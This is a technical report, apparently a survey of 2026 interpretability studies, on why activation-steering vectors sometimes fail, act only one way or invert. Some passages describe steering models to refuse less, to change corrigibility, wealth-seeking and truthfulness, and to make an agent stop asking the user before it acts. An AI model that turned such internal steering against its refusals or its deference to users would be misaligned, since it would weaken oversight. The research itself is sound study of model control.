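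A reachable output can also seem unreachable because the steering coefficient is too small, as in Subramani's examples of ordinary concept steering. Adding a vector for positive sentiment left the sentence "the desserts were very bland" unchanged at coefficients of 0.5 and 1.0, but changed "bland" to "tasty" at 1.5 and 2.0. An experimenter who read only the text and stopped at 1.0 would have recorded a failure.

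### Steered states that no prompt produces

Success with a prompt doesn't guarantee success with a steering vector, or the reverse, because the two produce different internal states. Only finitely many prompts are short enough to fit in a context window, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely moves the residual stream to a point that no prompt produces.

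The proof uses the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from some prompt, as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, so finding one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero rules out the first case. Exact matches therefore have probability zero when the weights start from a standard random distribution, and this remains true after a finite amount of training.

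The result covers random vectors and difference-of-means vectors from at least two examples per class. Someone could choose a vector that produces a match at one token position, but it would almost surely not produce a match at the next. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU and does not cover models that round their numbers to low precision.

Mishra and colleagues also tried to recover prompts from activations in three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until the activation matches. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they instead accepted the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and that prompt produced unsteered answers.

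The theorem distinguishes internal states, not behaviours. It holds even for a push too small to change any output, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Their experiments show that different states can lead to similar outputs. They put up to 64 examples of steered answers into the prompt of Llama 3.2 1B. With 32 or more, the model refused less often, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. Prompts and steering vectors may therefore be able to produce largely the same behaviours, even though the internal states almost never match.

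### Detecting a behaviour and controlling it

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tried several vectors for the same behaviour in Gemma 2 2B, whose stream has 2,304 entries. Besides the difference of means, they used directions from the unembedding matrix, in which each token's row is the direction that raises its logit. They averaged the rows for words that typically open one kind of answer and subtracted the average for words that open the opposite kind.

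For output format, a single vector both detected and controlled the behaviour. When Galeone and colleagues asked for JSON, a structured data format, the model always enclosed its answer in code fences, the marks that set off a block of code. They subtracted the row for the fence from the row for an opening brace to get a direction. The stream's position along this direction separated fenced answers from unfenced ones. When they added the direction at layers 20 to 25, every answer still had fences below α = 2.5, and none did at α = 3.5. All the answers remained valid and correct, and the push was 0.6% of the stream's length. None of 100 random directions of the same length had any effect.

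Made-up answers were harder to control. Galeone and colleagues asked 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a linear classifier separated the two groups with an AUC of 1.000, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Yet the model invented answers to about 70% of the questions about nonexistent things.

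The difference-of-means vector also had an AUC of 1.000, but adding it made the model refuse less and invent more, so it was an inverted steering vector. Adding a detector built from the unembedding rows of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" at α = 15 reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40% without making the model refuse real questions. The model could therefore be steered to refuse these questions, but the difference of means was the wrong input for doing so.

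Galeone and colleagues built the controlling direction from the rows of refusal words such as "cannot". Its cosine with the row-based detector was 0.12, an angle of about 83°, and its cosine with the difference of means was −0.06. Unrelated directions in this stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. The cosine with the row-based detector stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and was the same before and after instruction tuning. They interpret this as a stable property of language models.

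The word lists suggest a simpler explanation. Both directions raise "I" and lower "The", while one raises "It" and the other lowers it. The detector has five words on each side and the refusal direction has four. If all the rows had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, "I" and "The" would each add 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05 to the dot product and "It" would subtract 0.05. The two directions would have lengths √0.4 and √0.5, so their cosine would be 0.05/√0.2, or about 0.11. Real rows only roughly fit this description, but the same lists would tend to give a similar value in any model. The figure of −0.06 doesn't depend on overlapping words, so it is better evidence that detecting a behaviour and controlling it can require different directions.

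Galeone and colleagues then rotated the detector towards the refusal direction:

d(θ) = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d_refuse⊥,

where d_refuse⊥ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to the detector, scaled to length 1. At 15°, the weights are 0.97 and 0.26. On 30 new questions with obviously invented names, refusals rose from 40% to 73%. On 30 with plausible invented facts, such as a treaty that never existed, they rose from 13% to 60%. The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions.

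These are large gains over no steering, but they don't show that the rotation helped, because there are no results for the unrotated detector on the same questions. In an earlier trial with 20 fake questions, the refusal rate was 60% without steering, 85% with the unrotated detector and 90% at 15°. The last two differ by one question. The rate was between 80% and 90% at every angle tested from 0° to 90°, which suggests that many directions work.

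Galeone and colleagues reject using the cosine between detector and controller to predict whether a behaviour is steerable. When they compared a difference-of-means detector with the controlling direction, the cosine was near chance for both format and made-up answers. Format had looked aligned only because the same vector had served as both detector and controller. There is also no unique detector to compare with the controller, since the two detectors for made-up answers both worked almost perfectly but had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other. The two behaviours differed in how well the controlling direction could also detect them, with an AUC of about 1 for format and about 0.7 for made-up answers. This difference was observed in only two behaviours and has not been tested as a general rule.

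Results from the other models support their caution. Llama 3.2 1B, with a cosine of 0.20, refused every fake question, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 40% of them. Gemma 2 9B had a cosine of 0.13, almost the same as the 2-billion-parameter version, but the intervention that worked on the smaller model did not work on the larger one. Later layers may have counteracted the intervention, or the larger model may have needed a different vector. Galeone and colleagues leave the cause open.

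### How much the direction matters

A good detector may be a poor controller because it favours entries that vary little within each class, and the behaviour may not depend on those entries. Suppose the class means differ by v = (1, 1), and the activations within each class have variance 4 in the first entry and 0.04 in the second. The best detector weights each entry by its difference divided by its variance, which gives (0.25, 25), so it relies almost entirely on the second entry. If the activations are normally distributed, its AUC is almost 1, compared with 0.76 when v is used as the detector. But if the behaviour depends only on the first entry, a push of length 1 along v moves that entry by 0.71, while a push of the same length along the best detector's direction moves it by only 0.01.

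Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this trade-off with a continuous family of directions,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹v,

where Σ is the covariance within the classes and λ is a number they varied. A small λ gives a direction adapted to detection, and a very large one gives v itself. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To keep stronger pushes from winning automatically, they compared directions at doses that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

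The best detector differed from the best steering direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and the best steering direction was closer to v. At the main layer, the best detector had only 21 to 64% of v's steering effect for truthfulness, but steered sentiment about as well as v (99 to 111%). An intermediate direction steered sentiment 27 to 56% better than v, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for detection and steering matched.

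Choosing the wrong direction can therefore make a vector nearly five times weaker, which could easily make a moderate slope look flat. But the difference of means already worked in these tests, so they don't show how often a better direction would work for a behaviour that seemed unsteerable.

Another failure in the same study may be due to distance instead of direction. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "unknown" to make them decline to answer factual questions from PopQA. On questions where a model's wrong answers varied from sample to sample, the refusal rate rose by 18 to 44 percentage points. On questions where the model repeated the same wrong answer in at least four of five samples, it rose by only 2 to 5 points. The vector and dose were the same, so confident answers probably start further from the point where the model would decline. A larger dose might still make it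 decline.

### A readable concept that leaves behaviour alone

A null result is hardest to interpret when nobody knows whether the model uses the concept at all. People take different risks after a gain or loss depending on whether it is still on paper or already settled, which economists call the realisation effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B. They computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 18 from 756 matched pairs of prompts, and it also separated paper outcomes from settled ones on new prompts.

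They then steered the model along this direction on 648 prompts in which it had to choose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. Positive coefficients point towards settled outcomes. The table shows the changes relative to no steering.

| Steering coefficient | Mean change in wager | Mean change in risk level | Median change in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 11.80 | 0.094 | 0 |
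| 50 | 7.24 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 75 | 8.21 | −0.025 | 0 |
| 100 | 15.24 | −0.050 | 0 |
| 150 | 12.80 | −0.080 | 0 |

The median answer never changed, and the mean wager rose slightly whether Walsh and Barkett added or subtracted the vector, so the curve is flat rather than reversed.

One explanation is that the model represents the distinction but its wager doesn't depend on it. Wagers were 84 francs higher for prompts that scored one standard deviation higher along the direction, but the difference fell to 5 francs after adjustment for topic, amount and other features of the prompt. Within matched pairs, the difference along the direction had a correlation of only 0.07 with the difference in wagers. If the wager doesn't depend on the distinction, a vector that represents the distinction perfectly should have no effect, but a different vector, perhaps one for caution, might change the wager easily.

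The push may also have been too small. Walsh and Barkett asked the model whether each outcome was settled or on paper. It answered "settled" 14% of the time without steering, 20% at +100 and 12% at −100, so the push barely affected even the judgement it was most closely related to. Some of these prompts contained the instruction twice, and the vector came from a slightly different set of examples. The number of usable pairs of answers fell only from 476 to 473 between coefficients of 50 and 150, which suggests that a stronger push would still have produced usable answers. Sadeghi and Becker note that Gemma 3 12B has a much longer stream than their other models, and they scaled each push to the stream's length. Walsh and Barkett used fixed lengths, so a coefficient of 150 may be small relative to the stream.

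### What would show that a behaviour is out of reach

Whether a behaviour is reachable by steering depends on whether the operator may choose a new vector for each prompt. In the earlier example of apologies and condolences, the behaviour is reachable on each prompt taken separately, but no single vector reaches it on all of them. In such a case, the stronger version of the mismatch account and the control-theoretic account describe the same fact.

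To test a fixed vector, an experimenter would optimise it on a varied set of prompts, capping its length so that the text stays coherent, and then score it on new prompts and in free text. If the optimised vector worked on the new prompts, the problem was the original vector. If it worked only on the training prompts, it would probably have stored something specific to them, as a sentence-recovering vector can. If it failed even on the training prompts, that would be the best evidence that the behaviour is out of reach at that layer and dose, provided the same optimiser succeeded on other behaviours with similar starting scores. The experimenter could then repeat the test with a separate vector for each prompt to see whether feedback could help.

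None of these steering studies ran such a test on a behaviour for which the difference of means had failed. Different interventions worked for made-up answers in Gemma 2 2B and for corrigibility in Phi, so both failures were due to the vector rather than the model. So far there is no case in which a serious search found no intervention that works. Gemma 2 9B would be a good model for such a search, because an intervention that works in Gemma 2 2B fails there, and the optimiser could start from that intervention.

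## Is one-way steering caused by saturation?

In the control-theoretic account, one-way steering comes from saturation. The score can saturate when a probability is already close to its ceiling. The network itself can also saturate through normalisation, and converting the score to log-odds doesn't remove that limit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse score saturation in a simplified model and network saturation in a real transformer.

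### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model gives each context (the text so far) its own vector h, and a matrix W turns h into logits. It has no attention, stacked layers or normalisation. Every token belongs to exactly one concept, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token z follows contexts of its own concept with probability a(z) and all other contexts with a lower probability b(z). Training is assumed to be perfect, so the softmax of Wh equals these probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed list of tokens.

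The steering vector v is the usual difference of means, and adding αv changes the logits by αWv. In a perfectly trained model, each logit equals the token's log-probability plus a constant for the context. The entry of Wv for token z is therefore, up to a constant that softmax ignores,

M(z) = (average log-probability of z after contexts with the concept) − (average after contexts without it).

M(z) is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. The steered probability is

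p(z, α) = p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·e^(αM(z′)),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Each token grows or shrinks at its own exponential rate, but the probabilities must still add up to 1. As a result, the slope of a token's log-probability is M(z) minus the current average of M over all tokens. That average rises with α, because tokens with a high M gain weight. Most tokens therefore become more likely until the average overtakes their own M, and less likely after that. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising, and only those with the lowest M fall throughout.

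The table works through a made-up vocabulary of four tokens and a vector for joy.

| Token | M | α = −2 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ecstatic" | 2 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.072 | 0.295 | 0.844 |
| "glad" | 1 | 0.004 | 0.090 | 0.238 | 0.359 | 0.139 |
| "the" | 0 | 0.212 | 0.600 | 0.583 | 0.324 | 0.017 |
| "sad" | −1 | 0.784 | 0.300 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 0.000 |
| Joy in total | | 0.004 | 0.100 | 0.310 | 0.654 | 0.983 |
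| Log-odds of joy | | −5.4 | −2.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 4.0 |

The probability of "the" peaks near α = 0.45, and that of "glad" peaks near α = 2.1. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that tokens outside the target concept always peak at a lower dose than tokens inside it. This suggests a useful range of doses, in which the target tokens are already becoming more likely but no single token dominates yet. The peaks also shift with the context, so the best dose depends on the prompt.

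The total for joy follows an S-shaped curve, which the theorem expresses with the function tanh. The tanh form is not very informative by itself, because any probability p equals (1 + tanh(L/2))/2, where L is its log-odds. The main result is that L for the target concept always rises with α, because its slope, the average M of the target tokens minus the average M of the rest, is always positive. In the example, the slope stays between about 1.4 and 2 at every dose, positive or negative.

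A one-way curve in log-odds is therefore impossible in this simplified model. If a real language model produces one, the cause must be something the simplified model leaves out, such as normalisation, nonlinear layers or a vector that doesn't favour the target tokens.

The model also gives the exact size of the quadratic rise in average prediction error near α = 0:

½ · (average variance of M) · α²,

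where the variance is over the tokens that could come next. In the example the variance is 0.39, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.049 at α = 0.5 and at α = −0.5. The exact values are 0.052 and 0.047. Small doses thus do about the same damage in both directions.

### A ceiling on the score

Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 0.95 without steering, and each unit of α adds 1 to its log-odds.

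| α | Log-odds | Probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −3.06 | 0.045 | −0.905 |
| −2 | 0.94 | 0.72 | −0.23 |
| 0 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 0 |
| +2 | 4.94 | 0.993 | +0.043 |

At a dose of 2, the downward change is more than five times the upward one, although the vector works equally well in both directions.

The ceiling explanation can be tested, because the slope measured at negative doses predicts the effect at positive doses. If the probability is 0.95 without steering and 0.72 at α = −2, it should be 0.993 at α = +2. With sampled text, distinguishing 0.993 from 0.95 takes about 120 independent responses at each dose, so many small experiments could not tell a ceiling from a real failure.

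### A limit inside the network

Normalisation limits the stream itself. Let v have length 1, and split the stream before the final normalisation into a component s along v and a remainder of length r at right angles to it. After the operator adds αv and the model divides by the total length, the component along v is

(s + α) / √((s + α)² + r²),

up to a fixed scale. It approaches 1 for large positive α and −1 for large negative α, while everything else in the stream shrinks towards zero. The later layers' bounded response doesn't change these limits. The log-odds between any two tokens therefore also approach a fixed value, whereas in the simplified model they can grow forever.

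With s = 0 and r = 1, pushes of 0.5, 1 and 2 give normalised components of 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89. Normalisation has little effect until the push is nearly as long as the stream, so it can't explain failures at much smaller pushes, such as the push of 0.6% of the stream's length that removed code fences in Gemma 2 2B.

The response is one-way only if the stream already points along v. With s = 2 and r = 1, the component starts at 0.89. A push of +2 raises it to 0.97, while a push of −2 lowers it to 0. An experimenter can check for this alignment before steering by measuring the cosine between the stream and v.

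The limits under v and −v need not be opposite in meaning. With the common root-mean-square normalisation, reversing v reverses the sign of every limiting logit, so the least likely tokens under v become the most likely under −v. Suppose the limiting logits under a joy vector are 5 for "happiness", 0 for "the", −1 for "sadness" and −6 for a closing bracket. Under −v they are −5, 0, 1 and 6. If these were the only tokens, the bracket would have a probability of 99% and "sadness" less than 1%.

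A two-option test would miss this. The log-odds of "sadness" over "happiness" rise from −6 to 6, which looks like complete success, but the model would write brackets. How the experimenter builds the vector also matters. If the negative examples are ordinary text instead of sad text, nothing in the construction makes −v point towards sadness.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, using 12 concepts such as joy, evil, lying and mathematics. They tracked the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. The probabilities of most of these tokens rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. The pattern held when they built the vector from only ten texts per class. Steering at early layers gave weaker results because the tokens that came to dominate were less often related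 to the concept.

The predicted U-shaped cost also appeared in every model, on a million tokens of web text.

The S-shaped curve was less reliable for whole concepts, and the paper describes that prediction as "more often true than false". At each dose, a judge model checked 32 completions for each of 12 prompts for any word linked to the concept. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying. In some settings, a punctuation mark became the most likely token, and the text degenerated before the concept could appear.

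In other settings, the curve dipped partway up before rising again. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the judge counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil at low doses, which created a false early peak. A stricter judge prompt removed most of that peak. So damaged text and judging errors can bend a curve without any saturation.

Sampling can also hide a real effect when a behaviour is rare, just as it can near the ceiling. If steering raises a behaviour from one response in 100,000 to one in 1,000, its log-odds rise by 4.6, but 384 completions would probably contain no example of it, and the curve would look flat.

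### Near-perfect S-curves

The cleanest dose-response curves come from *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026), a study of how seven models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters represent time horizons, such as "this afternoon" or "in a decade". Gupta and Shenk steered the models from a short horizon towards a long one, raising the steering coefficient from 0 to 1 in ten steps, and fitted an S-shaped logistic curve for each layer, model and type of prompt. The median R² across 468 fits was 0.99999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

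For prompts that named the time, the median curve started at a probability of 0.017, passed 0.5 at a coefficient of 0.33 and ended at a probability of 1.00. The median steepness was 13.4, so log-odds rose by about 13 over the whole range. Such a curve flattens at the top because probability cannot exceed 1, even though the fitted log-odds are still rising.

Gupta and Shenk steered the model, let the remaining layers run, and then scored the final layer with a linear classifier rather than measuring the model's behaviour. The classifier takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries and passes it through the logistic function. If the final stream changes linearly with the dose, the score must therefore follow a logistic curve. The fits show that the later layers passed the push on almost linearly, but they don't show that generated text follows the same curve.

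In another experiment, Gupta and Shenk changed only the component of the stream along the difference between the short-horizon and long-horizon means, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities hardly changed at any layer, which is a reason for caution, although Gupta and Shenk could not rule out an error in that run.

With prompts that only implied the horizon, the classifier gave Gemma 2 2B a 0.93 probability of a long horizon before any steering, so steering could add at most 0.07. Gupta and Shenk steered only towards long horizons, so their curves can't show whether steering towards short horizons would have had an equally strong effect.

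### How to tell the causes apart

Saturation is one of several possible causes of a one-way curve, and they leave different traces. The others are rectifiers, which respond to a push in only one direction; drift, which changes the behaviour whether or not anyone steers; a poor steering vector; and damage to the text.

| Cause | Dose-response curve in log-odds | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Probability ceiling | Keeps moving on both sides | The missing effect returns on prompts where the behaviour is less common |
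| Normalisation | Flattens when the push nears the stream's length | The cosine between stream and vector predicts the flat side |
| Rectifier | Bends, possibly at a small dose | A different vector at the same layer may still work |
| Drift | Changes with the layer | The unsteered stream moves the same way from layer to layer |
| Poor vector | Weak or wrong in both directions | An optimised vector of the same length works |
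| Damage | Loses height on both sides | Predictions on unrelated text get worse under both signs |

Damage can make a vector that works in both directions seem to work in only one. If y(α) is the score at dose α, the effect of a dose can be split into a directional part, D = (y(α) − y(−α))/2, and a common part, C = (y(α) + y(−α))/2 − y(0). The positive dose changes the score by C + D and the negative dose by C − D. Suppose the vector shifts the score by 1 in the intended direction and damage lowers it by 1 at either dose. Then D = 1 and C = −1, so the changes are 0 and −2, and the vector appears able only to suppress.

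Raj's judged refusal scores fit this description. They were 2.25 at the negative dose, 2.62 at zero and 2.51 at the positive dose, which gives D = 0.13 and C = −0.24. A rectifier would also produce a common part, so we can't identify damage from the split alone, but we can by checking unrelated text.

### Captions with no room to move

*Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026) shows a clear ceiling in a study of pictures with two interpretations, such as the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. The study used LLaVA-1.6-7B, which passes an image through an encoder and then describes it with a language model. Agate steered the encoder with vectors built from sparse autoencoder features for each interpretation.

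Without steering, the captions described a duck for 11 of 12 images. Steering towards "duck" left the count at 11 at every dose. Steering towards "rabbit" produced rabbit captions for 4 of the 12 images at the highest dose, and the text was still fluent. This asymmetry is best explained by a ceiling effect, since only one image was left for the duck vector to change. Measuring the log-odds of "duck" over "rabbit" in the model's answer to a direct question would show whether the duck vector has any effect.

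Saturation can't explain the results for pictures that can be read as either a young or an old woman, because none of the seven captions gave either interpretation before steering. None did at any of six steering strengths in either direction. Steering did reach the language model, since the captions began to mention hair and elaborate accessories. Agate concludes that the model settles on an interpretation somewhere after the image encoder.

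The scoring method may also have hidden an effect. A caption counted as a success only if it gave a specific interpretation and that interpretation was the right one. If 1% of captions give a specific interpretation and steering raises the share of "young" among them from 50% to 90%, the success rate rises only from 0.5% to 0.9%. Even a much larger effect could go undetected with seven captions, since a true success rate of 35% would produce no successes about one time in twenty.

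The vector is therefore a poor match for this score, whether or not it represents age correctly. Agate had already found that the model chose an interpretation for four such pictures when the question named both options. Asking that question again while steering would show whether the vector changes the model's choice.

Steering also worked in only one direction on a third group, ten pictures with hidden faces, although neither interpretation was near a ceiling. It raised one interpretation from 30% to 60% but left the other at 50%. The increase is only three pictures, too few to identify the cause.

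### The easier push towards English

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) studied seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that steering towards English worked over a wider range of layers and doses than steering away from it. This pattern held for the language pairs that included English but not for the Chinese–Spanish pair.

In Qwen 3.5 2B, Srivastav measured the share of Chinese characters in the output. Without steering, the share was almost zero for English prompts and 0.890 for Chinese prompts. Steering English prompts towards Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23 of 24. Steering Chinese prompts towards English worked across much more of the network, and a dose of 2 at layer 18 lowered the share to 0.003.

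Steering could nevertheless switch the language almost completely in both directions. At layer 18 and a dose of 5, it raised the Chinese share to 0.994 on English prompts and lowered it to 0.001 on Chinese ones. Random vectors of the same length left the shares at 0.027 and 0.866. The two directions therefore differ in how easily the operator can switch the language, which neither a ceiling nor a strict rectifier explains.

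A poor vector is also unlikely to be the main cause. Both directions used the same vector, so if it were unrelated to language, steering should have failed in both.

Drift fits the results best. If the layers tend to move the residual stream towards English, they will strengthen an early push towards English and weaken an early push towards Chinese. Pushes towards Chinese would then work mainly in late layers, where few layers remain to undo them. The pattern is absent for Chinese and Spanish, which is consistent with this explanation.

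But a difference in starting points could produce much of the same pattern. If the share of Chinese characters behaved like a probability, a share of 0.89 would be 2.1 log-odds from an even split, while a share of 0.01 would be 4.6 away. Steering towards Chinese would then require a larger change, and fewer layers would have enough gain to produce it.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by measuring the log-odds of starting the answer in Chinese rather than English, and comparing how much they change per unit of dose at each layer. If only the starting points differ, the change should be about the same size in both directions. If there is drift, pushes towards Chinese at early layers should fade as they pass through later layers, while early pushes towards English should not.

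### Behaviours that steering suppresses but does not replace

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) steered five traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The model worked as an agent in 50 scenarios, where it could ask the user for help, search the web, run code or handle files. Without steering, it averaged 1.04 requests to the user and 0.30 other tool calls per scenario.

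A vector for autonomy reduced the requests to 0.12 and raised the other calls to 2.10. Vectors for persistence and risk calibration also reduced the requests, but did not reliably increase the other calls. With the risk calibration vector, the model made no tool calls in 70% of scenarios, compared with 38% without steering.

A ceiling on the behaviour can't be the cause, because the same model acted much more often when steered with the autonomy vector. Normalisation is unlikely to be the cause, because a vector for eagerness to use tools, added at the same layer as the risk vector and almost equal to it in length, raised the other calls to 4.00 per scenario.

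The best explanation for one-way steering is a poor vector, possibly combined with damage. Yap derived the risk and tool-use vectors from linear classifiers that predicted their traits almost equally well, with R² of 0.795 and 0.792. The two vectors were nearly at right angles, and only the tool-use vector redirected behaviour. Yap concludes that the risk vector predicts its trait without causing it.

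The scoring makes the failed vectors look better than they were. Yap counts a scenario as autonomous if the model never asks the user for help, so a model that does nothing gets the maximum score. This probably explains why the persistence and risk vectors had a larger measured effect on autonomy (1.29 standard deviations) than the autonomy vector itself (0.94). The scoring problem also weakens Yap's conclusion that all five vectors mainly act on a single tendency to act independently, although measures based on other tool calls give that conclusion some support.

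Yap tested only positive doses, so these results can't establish a one-way curve in the usual sense. Testing negative doses would show whether the risk vector has any directional effect. Reading the model's responses in the scenarios without tool calls would show whether it gave a sensible answer or broke down. If a vector optimised at the same layer and with the same length made the model take more risks, the original vector was the problem.

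### Side effects that depend on the sign

Steering can also have asymmetric effects on abilities it wasn't meant to change. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of controlling two Gemma 2 models. In the smaller model, some weak positive doses raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Reversing the vector removed these gains or turned them into losses.

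This is consistent with the theorem that small doses in either direction do equal damage, because the theorem covers only the error that training minimised, and only for a perfectly trained model. Accuracy on a particular test need not be at its maximum at α = 0, so it can have a slope there. Suppose accuracy changes by 2α − 4α² percentage points. A dose of 0.25 then gains 0.25 points, a dose of −0.25 loses 0.75, and doses larger than 0.5 in either direction reduce accuracy.

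This pattern can occur without a ceiling. Yang and colleagues attribute it to entangled concepts, where a vector for one concept also changes others. In this report's terms, the vector is impure, and its extra content produces the directional part of the side effect.

Chance could also contribute to one-way steering. When an experimenter tries many methods and doses, a few will beat the unsteered model by luck, and those gains will tend to vanish when the vector is reversed. To rule this out, the experimenter could select the promising doses on half of the questions, then test both signs of the vector on the other half, alongside random vectors of the same length.

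## Do flipped effects show that the gain changes sign?

Researchers describe three different findings as flipped effects. Some vectors lower the behaviour at every dose. Others raise it on some prompts and lower it on others, which are called anti-steerable prompts. A third group raises it at small doses and lowers it at large ones. In control theory, only a gain that changes sign with the prompt or the dose counts as a reversal. A gain that is negative everywhere is no harder to control than a positive one, because the operator only has to change the sign of the coefficient once.

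These cases can be hard to tell apart because the result depends on which doses the experimenter tries. The curve y = α − α²/4 rises until α = 2 and then falls. At α = −1, 0 and 1, the scores are −1.25, 0 and 0.75, so the vector seems to work in both directions. Over doses from 1 to 6, the rank correlation between dose and score is −0.90, so the same vector seems to have the opposite effect. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) proposes two separate tests. The first applies the intervention with the opposite sign to prompts that already show the target behaviour, and measures whether the output moves back. The second varies the strength and measures whether progress towards the target rises with it. A vector with this curve could pass one test and fail the other.

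### Detectors that push the wrong way

The best evidence for a gain that is negative throughout comes from *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026), in which Torop, Masoomi and Dy steered single attention heads. An attention layer contains many heads, and each one computes a small vector from the stream and adds a transformed copy of that vector to the stream. The steering vector for a head is the difference between its average outputs on texts with and without the concept.

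Torop and colleagues call such a vector inverted if it meets three conditions. It must detect the concept well, as measured by AUC. The rank correlation between α and the average score must be strongly negative. And the effect must be large, where

effect = (highest average score at α ≤ 0) − (lowest average score at α ≥ 0).

For a regular vector, the effect is the highest score at α ≥ 0 minus the lowest at α ≤ 0, and the correlation must be positive. Both the effect and the correlation are calculated only from doses that leave the output intact. The correlation is necessary because the effect alone can mislead. For example, if steering in either direction lowers the score by 0.3, the effect is 0.3 under both definitions.

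Torop and colleagues tested steering for corrigibility, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They steered every head that detected a concept well, at more than 40 doses, and scored the answers to two-option questions. They discarded doses that produced more invalid answers or led the model to choose the same option over 80% of the time. For each of the 15 model-concept pairs, they selected three inverted and three regular vectors and retested them on new questions. In Qwen, a vector for wealth-seeking had an AUC of 0.97, an effect of 0.5 and a rank correlation of −1, so the average score fell at every step as the dose rose.

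Unlike selected examples, a full count for Gemma shows how common inversion is. The table pools all five concepts and includes only vectors with a rank correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction.

| Vectors in Gemma 3 12B | Single heads (529 tested) | Residual stream (91 tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted, effect at least 0.1 | 85 | 4 |
| Inverted, effect at least 0.3 | 42 | 0 |
| Inverted, effect at least 0.5 | 21 | 0 |
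| Regular, effect at least 0.1 | 95 | 13 |
| Regular, effect at least 0.3 | 52 | 9 |
| Regular, effect at least 0.5 | 32 | 8 |

Of the heads with an effect of at least 0.3, 45% were inverted. In this group, the direction in which a vector detects the concept predicts the direction in which it will push little better than chance.

These results are averages over prompts. They show that the average gain is negative, but the gain could still change sign between prompts, and an inverted vector may work as intended on a minority of them.

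### How a detector can have a negative gain

An air conditioner uses more power in hot weather, so its power use is a good sign of heat, but turning it up makes the room colder. A head could behave the same way if it becomes active when a concept is present and its output suppresses that concept.

A head can also be inverted when its own output promotes the concept, if a later part of the network more than cancels it. Suppose each unit of α raises the score directly by 0.5. It also raises the activity of a later component by 0.8, and each unit of that activity lowers the score by 1.5. The total gain is

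0.5 + 0.8 × (−1.5) = −0.7.

The vector's AUC depends only on the head's output before steering, so it can be close to 1 whatever the later component does.

This gain stays negative only while the later component keeps responding. If the component's activity can rise by at most 1.2, it saturates at α = 1.5.

| α | Direct effect | Effect through the later component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
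| 1.5 | 0.75 | −1.80 | −1.05 |
| 3 | 1.50 | −1.80 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 2.50 | −1.80 | 0.70 |

Beyond α = 1.5 the gain is +0.5, and beyond α = 3.6 the vector raises the score above its starting point. Saturation in one path can therefore cause a true reversal as α increases. The wealth-seeking vector in Qwen showed no such reversal in its usable range.

An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by steering a head while holding all later components at their unsteered values. A positive effect would mean that later components cause the inversion, while a negative effect would mean that the head itself suppresses the concept.

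Torop and colleagues instead steered one head and measured how far each later head's output moved along the later head's own steering vector. They divided this movement by the output's normal spread between prompts. The slope of the result against α is positive if the later head reacts as though the concept were more present, and negative if it reacts as though the concept were absent. They averaged the slopes over all later heads that detect the concept well.

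The average was mostly negative for inverted vectors and positive for regular ones. It separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.91 on the 90 selected vectors, half of them inverted, and its sign alone classified 82% correctly. On the 36 vectors with the strongest and steadiest effects, the AUC was 0.99. Torop and colleagues took these measurements at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so the inversion can't come from the model correcting its own text.

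They describe the response as a "diagnostic correlate" of inversion, not as its explanation. Both the suppressing head and the overcompensating component would make later heads respond as though the concept were absent.

### Correcting the sign

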